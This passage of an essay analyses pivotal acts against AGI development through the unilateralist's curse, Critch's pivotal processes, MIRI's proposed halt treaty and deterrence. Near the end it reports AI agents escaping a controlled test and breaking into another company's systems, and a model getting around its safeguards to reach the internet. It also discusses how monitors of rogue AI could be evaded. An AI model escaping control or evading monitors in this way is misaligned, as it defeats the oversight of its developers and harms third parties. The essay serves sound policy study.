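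If V is +1 and ten agents all have to join in, the chance that they all do is 18 per cent. The lowest estimate decides the outcome in this case, and the remedy is to be slower to refuse. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, stresses that someone who can veto other people's initiatives is as exposed to error as someone who can act alone. This bears on the taboo against discussing pivotal acts, because if any one objector can stop a discussion, the most worried person in the community decides what everyone else may talk about.

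### Galileo, Ellsberg and other useful rebels

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries thought they were wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it was a bad idea, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet.

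They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well better than those that went badly. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. The principle would then permit Ellsberg's leak, but it would also be much easier to get around, because somebody set on acting alone can usually think of a wider public that would approve. Their third reply seems to me the best, if only because it concedes more. They say unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past because people were otherwise far too deferential. In that case, the curse would have helped offset the deference, and following the principle would have made things worse.

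*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that concession further. Its examples of helpful unilateralists include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that loyalty, the wish to fit in, and the threat of lawsuits, prison and lost funding still strongly discourage people from acting alone. A general rule of conformity would discourage them further, so the paper recommends that opponents of an action point to the specific harm it would do.

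Some replies to that essay accept this about the past but not about the future. One commenter argues that if the machine gun's inventor hadn't come up with it, someone else would have slightly later, whereas a new invention could now end human history. Another answers that people in every age could have said the same. The first commenter seems to have the better argument about AGI, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

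Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the rest of the world's wishes. Countries have learned to handle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, which also make them share what they know. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, which is meant to catch the dangers.

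On this view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards. Armstrong cites future AI as an example of all three.

### Would careful reasoners fall for it?

Another reply, from game theory, is that the curse affects only agents who take their own estimates at face value. Suppose that fifteen scientists are each deciding whether to publish a risky discovery. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful discovery has about a 99 per cent chance of being published.

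A more careful scientist notices that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, their silence means they all think publication would be harmful, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, she can't tell from their silence what the others think, and she may as well trust her own impression.

The scientists can escape the loop by randomizing, so that each one with a favourable impression publishes about 15 per cent of the time. The chance that a harmful discovery comes out then falls to about 43 per cent, though there is an 18 per cent chance that a good one never does. Adding more scientists hardly changes these figures, so disaster is no longer inevitable in a large group. But a majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

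Rational agents therefore avoid the worst of the curse, but they still do far worse than agents who can vote. They also need to know how many others there are, how reliable everyone's impressions are, and that the others reason the same way. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse without communicating, but doubt that people are rational enough to do so.

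### The lab that acts

Bostrom and colleagues take their examples from other fields, so applying the model to a pivotal act requires some interpretation. V would be the value of carrying out the act compared with holding back. A lab can overestimate V by thinking too well of its own alignment work or too badly of everyone else's. If several labs could burn all GPUs and one did, it would probably have made at least one of these mistakes.

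Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, which is uncomfortably close to the second mistake. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

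How much this counts against a lab depends on how many labs could act, which on Yudkowsky's argument is only one or a few. If only one lab could act, there is no curse, just the 16 per cent chance of error in the example. The chance that at least one lab errs is 29 per cent with two labs and 40 per cent with three.

But counting only those who can act at one moment may leave out too many. If the first lab declines, the next lab to build AGI faces the same choice, and Yudkowsky expects others to follow quickly. The count should include every lab that gets the chance before somebody acts or the world ends.

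The opinions of the labs that build AGI will also be unrepresentative. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but thought the initiative was a bad idea. Groups that decided against building AGI because they thought it too dangerous would have no say in how a lab used it.

Some of the remedies also work poorly for a pivotal act. A lab can't discuss a secret attack on its rivals' hardware with those rivals, and they would vote against it if asked. The lab could still raise its own threshold for acting, which requires no communication. Obeying existing law would rule out the attack, since destroying other people's property is a crime, but the law is less clear if a government orders the attack. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each nation follows its own laws, the same problem arises among nations.

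### Building AGI and breaking a halt

The curse applies equally to the decision to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this connection and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Suppose that building AGI is a clear mistake, with V at −2, so that any one project has only a 2 per cent chance of misjudging it. With 72 independent projects, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 81 per cent. Most of those projects could never have built AGI, and with five serious contenders the chance falls to 11 per cent. But the calculation still supports MIRI's premise that somebody will build AGI even if most developers are sensible. Anyone who uses the curse to argue against a pivotal act has to accept that it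 also applies to building AGI, which strengthens the case for doing something to stop the other developers.

Armstrong's test suggests that the curse is more serious for building AGI than for destroying it. Laws, police and strong social disapproval already discourage attacks on other people's computers, and some of that pressure may offset the bias towards acting. By contrast, money and prestige encourage developers to build AGI. However, the law may not restrain a lab whose AGI is powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act.

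Acting alone does no harm when the initiative really is good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a "flipside" of the curse. In this scenario, a single state solves alignment and shares the solution, and others adopt it because no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI.

A halt to AGI development is the opposite case, since one defector can ruin it by building AGI. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements, points out that a treaty needs every party's signature to come into being, but that most treaties let any party withdraw. A halt can therefore fail when the parties sign or at any time afterwards. If a halt is clearly worthwhile (V = +2) and needs ten parties, all ten will agree to it 79 per cent of the time. If they all reconsidered every year, with fresh, independent errors, the halt would have only a 32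 per cent chance of surviving five such decisions.

That is probably too pessimistic, because governments don't form a new and unrelated opinion every year, and a halt doesn't need the countries that can't build AGI. The parties can also make it harder to leave. A court with power over them, or a deposit that a defector would forfeit, would keep one party's misjudgment from ending the halt. A pivotal act avoids this weakness because it needs nobody's agreement, but it lets the most optimistic lab decide whether to act.

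### Where the model fits badly

The figures above assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and may share the same blind spots. If half the variance in their errors came from a common source, the chance that at least one of ten agents wrongly acted at V = −1 would fall from 82 to about 54 per cent. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken its remedies, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent take their opinions from one guru. Their apparent consensus reflects only one person's judgment.

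Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it. Rabbits do the same damage whoever releases them, but a pivotal act would be much safer if the lab's AGI were well aligned than if it were badly aligned. A lab might therefore be the only one in favour because it alone has good reason to be. It could learn little about its own system from its rivals' reluctance, though quite a lot about questions they all face, such as whether governments would retaliate. But each lab would also be tempted to believe that its own system is the safe one.

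Finally, the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. RAND, an American research organization, instead models the race to AGI as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a catastrophe as equally bad for every developer, whoever causes it. The risk therefore cancels out when each developer decides whether to wait or deploy, and the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision. These developers would deploy even if they all knew exactly how bad the disaster could be, whereas better estimates would stop the well-meaning agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model from acting too often.

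## Could many institutions achieve the same outcome together?

If developers will deploy a dangerous AI even knowing how bad the result could be, somebody has to change what they are able or allowed to do. Critch thinks many institutions should share that work. He argued for this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted in June 2022 partly in reply to *AGI Ruin*, which appeared the same month.

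Critch uses "pivotal outcome" to mean a safer state of the world, however people reach it. An institution that brings it about alone carries out a pivotal act, while several states and companies that each bring about part of it carry out a pivotal process. Critch can therefore oppose pivotal acts and still believe that humanity has to change course drastically.

### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. One institution could impose this on the world, which would be a pivotal act. Or companies could design and build the emitters while governments installed them, each on its own territory. Critch asks readers to assume, though he doesn't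 claim, that the system would be enough to make the world safe, so that he can discuss how such an outcome might come about.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, and he sees this as a reason for no single actor to attempt the whole change. That follows only if sharing the work makes it less dangerous, which is plausible for some kinds of work. For example, a lab would need extraordinary power to install emitters in a foreign city, whereas that country's government could pass a law.

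Critch thinks it is safer for many institutions to achieve the outcome together, because the change happens piece by piece instead of everywhere at once. He also thinks it is easier, because it doesn't alarm everyone else or require a lab to recruit people who think like "villains". The head of a technology company would have to wonder whether such an employee might one day leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company. Critch admits that outcomes are usually harder to reach through many actors, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

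This example led Yudkowsky to ask who would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He thought the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He also asked whether the "global dictatorship" in charge would send AI drones to kill political leaders who resisted, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He said nobody could judge whether Critch had a less frightening proposal until Critch made it more specific.

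This criticism of the example seems right. It weakens the general argument less, because a government that installs emitters under its own laws is not submitting to a dictatorship. The coercion begins with the countries that refuse, so a lot depends on how many there are and how much harm one of them could do, and Yudkowsky thinks one is enough to cause disaster.

Two commenters tried to work out what the monitoring would involve. One, whose career was in hardware and software systems, thought people exaggerate how easily attackers can break into well-designed machines. They sketched a group of computers that inspect internet traffic and can send only fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor. People would review each alert before any response. But the computers would have to read whatever a rogue AI chose to send them, and neither commenter could say what behaviour would reveal a rogue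 AI.

The other commenter saw no good way to build the detector. A crude one would either shut down every computer or miss the rogue AI, depending on how easily it was triggered. A precise one would need regular updates to keep up with new AI, and a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supplied them. Without updates, the designers would have to solve a very hard problem with no chance to correct mistakes later. The engineer added that a pulse emitter might in practice be a missile with a special warhead. A false alarm could then launch a missile from the United States into China or Russia.

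Another commenter wanted both sides to argue about particular outcomes. In their example, a lab with an AGI ensures that nobody else has the hardware to build one. They thought it was clear why this would make the world safe and, in principle, how the lab could do it. They knew of no equally concrete outcome that many institutions could achieve together. Someone else suggested the outcome that nobody builds autonomous AGI until alignment is solved. The reply was that a Manhattan Project to solve alignment had much better chances.

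Rob Bensinger worries mainly about delay. A cautious process may do little direct harm but still leave the world worse off by holding up help, as in his example of the blocked COVID-19 tests. He is glad to see the whole field slow down now. But once a careful lab is aligning and deploying its AGI, he expects careless rivals to be moving faster, so each additional hurdle makes the lab more likely to finish too late or cut corners. He also fears that a plan with many steps and participants will make it hard to see which part is supposed to save the world and whether that part has flaws. These are good reasons not to begin a pivotal process after somebody has built AGI, but they don't apply to a process that prevents anybody from building it.

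### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI (2024) announced that its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which it had been working towards since 2023. It had previously put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop AGI from spreading, because a worldwide agreement looked so hard to reach and enforce.

MIRI gave two reasons for the change. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and its own research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". It also had more hope in politics, because the public and policymakers were taking extinction risk more seriously than it had expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Later that year, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum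 on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

MIRI called the policy efforts in its new plan "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. One staff member dissented in a footnote, saying that she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and doubted that it should hope for much regulation within one to three years.

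At least one defender of pivotal acts changed course in the same way. This person had usually pictured an aligned AGI helping to create fast-running uploaded minds, which would then build a fully aligned AI. They came to think that international agreements had replaced AI-enabled pivotal acts as the best path. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another senior figure at MIRI, still hope that uploaded or otherwise enhanced humans will solve alignment, but they no longer think people should try to align an AGI first.

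In Critch's terms, MIRI gave up on the pivotal act but still wants the pivotal outcome, which is an end to the acute risk period. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does has less reason to follow its new strategy. One supporter of that strategy said in the comments that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected a solution in time.

### What a halt would require

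Four members of MIRI's technical governance team have since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

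The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. They could use up to 10^22 operations without restriction. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 the coalition would prohibit training. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models that need as much computation as some already in use. Existing models could stay in service.

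To check compliance, the coalition would track chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by following supply chains, measuring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check what the chips were being used for.

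Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and the prohibited scale of 10^24 in about two years. Somebody could therefore secretly exceed the monitoring threshold with an ordinary, uninspected cluster, but would need years, or many such clusters working together, to reach the prohibited scale.

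Limits on computing power also weaken as people find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers.

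The draft answers Yudkowsky's questions much better than the immune system did. It states who would be in charge, leaves most computers alone, and doesn't depend on recognizing a rogue AI from its internet traffic or on building an AGI.

The halt is less clearly a process shared by many institutions. The coalition's executive council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council would also have to approve every surprise inspection by consensus, which would seem to let either country block inspections of its own sites. The two countries' intelligence services would have to make up for any blocked inspections, and a country that suspected the other of cheating could undermine the halt by leaving.

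### Countries that never sign

The agreement would have to restrict countries that had not joined it, because one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues would deny those countries AI chips and the equipment to make them, and impose sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware in another country, whether or not that country had signed. The coalition would assume that any unauthorized training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could become a target even if it only wanted a somewhat better model.

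For countries that refuse, this brings back most of the coercion that Yudkowsky accused Critch of hiding. It still differs from burning all GPUs, because force would be used against a suspected violator instead of everyone, normally after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. The attacker would have to explain itself in public, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

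A single member could also decide to attack, with the council reviewing the decision only afterwards. The most alarmed government would then act for the rest, which would recreate the unilateralist's curse. If that government were American or Chinese, it could apparently veto any finding against itself.

The nuclear precedent is not very reassuring. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea signed it but later withdrew. The world has survived these four failures, but on the draft's assumptions it could not survive a comparable failure with AI.

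Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. Their belief that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence weakens this reply, because a company that lost control of it would have no such power to abuse. Their case for accepting the surveillance must rest mainly on the risk of extinction.

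### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another even without a signed agreement. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the same capabilities that are meant to trigger the pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is an argument against a treaty with no inspections and no threat of force, but Scher and colleagues do not propose such a treaty.

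"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have reason to disable a rival's AI project before it achieves superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everybody else. Each state can foresee this threat to its own project, so none gains by trying to get ahead of the rest. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says that it already describes the position of the major AI powers.

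If they are right, a lab that planned to shut down all its rivals would be an obvious target, and so would the country that sheltered it. The plan could provoke an attack that prevents it from being carried out. This resembles Critch's warning about frightened competitors, except that the competitors here are governments with armed forces.

Deterrence is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes" its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous state sets the limit. Progress in AI is also gradual and partly hidden, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. States would have to agree roughly on how much progress is too much, and avoid mistaking sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance how a confrontation would escalate, and to make their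 data centres more transparent to each other.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but finds it implausible that it could stop progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation, especially if projects became so well protected that only missiles could threaten them. Deterrence would then gain some time, but with increasing danger. It would not settle when development could safely resume, but the draft treaty suggests conditions for that, such as a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success.

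### The autumn of 2026

Critch had expected AI labs to develop surprising capabilities well before AGI, and he had expected outsiders who saw them to help bring in regulation. In 2026 there were such surprises, mostly accidents. *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, by two Reuters reporters (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without either company noticing at first. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" in posts that spread very widely. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had called for slower development.

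Amodei made his appeal on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's head of public policy asked for a national law requiring testing and allowing the government to block unsafe models.

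Outsiders did get involved, although a resignation and a series of break-ins seem to have influenced them more than any demonstration to neutral experts. Others were unconvinced, including President Trump, who called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Some people had similarly suspected the labs of ulterior motives when the labs raised antitrust law as an obstacle to their safety talks.

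The labs' behaviour since then has been mixed. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). He also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

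On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would regulate superintelligence, whereas MIRI wants to prevent it. A 14-day wait is also far shorter than a halt that might last decades. Both companies admit that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down, and neither company's promises bind anyone else.

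Binding rules have come more slowly. Bensinger and Seetharaman found in September that Congress had made little progress on bills to regulate AI, and none of the main federal proposals had become law by early December. American states have gone further, which has led to a dispute over whether federal law should override state law. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". China has proposed obligations for developers, security assessments and outside testing. No government has agreed to an international halt.

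Critch can point to rival companies that publicly joined forces, which he would not have expected from labs planning to destroy one another's hardware. But a developer who ignored every one of these appeals would have met very little resistance, as Yudkowsky can point out. Less than three months is a short time to judge legislatures, and Critch never said how long his process would take. But if Amodei's September forecast is right, rogue agents could be able to take over the internet sometime between March and September 2027, and his own company may begin training its next model in January.
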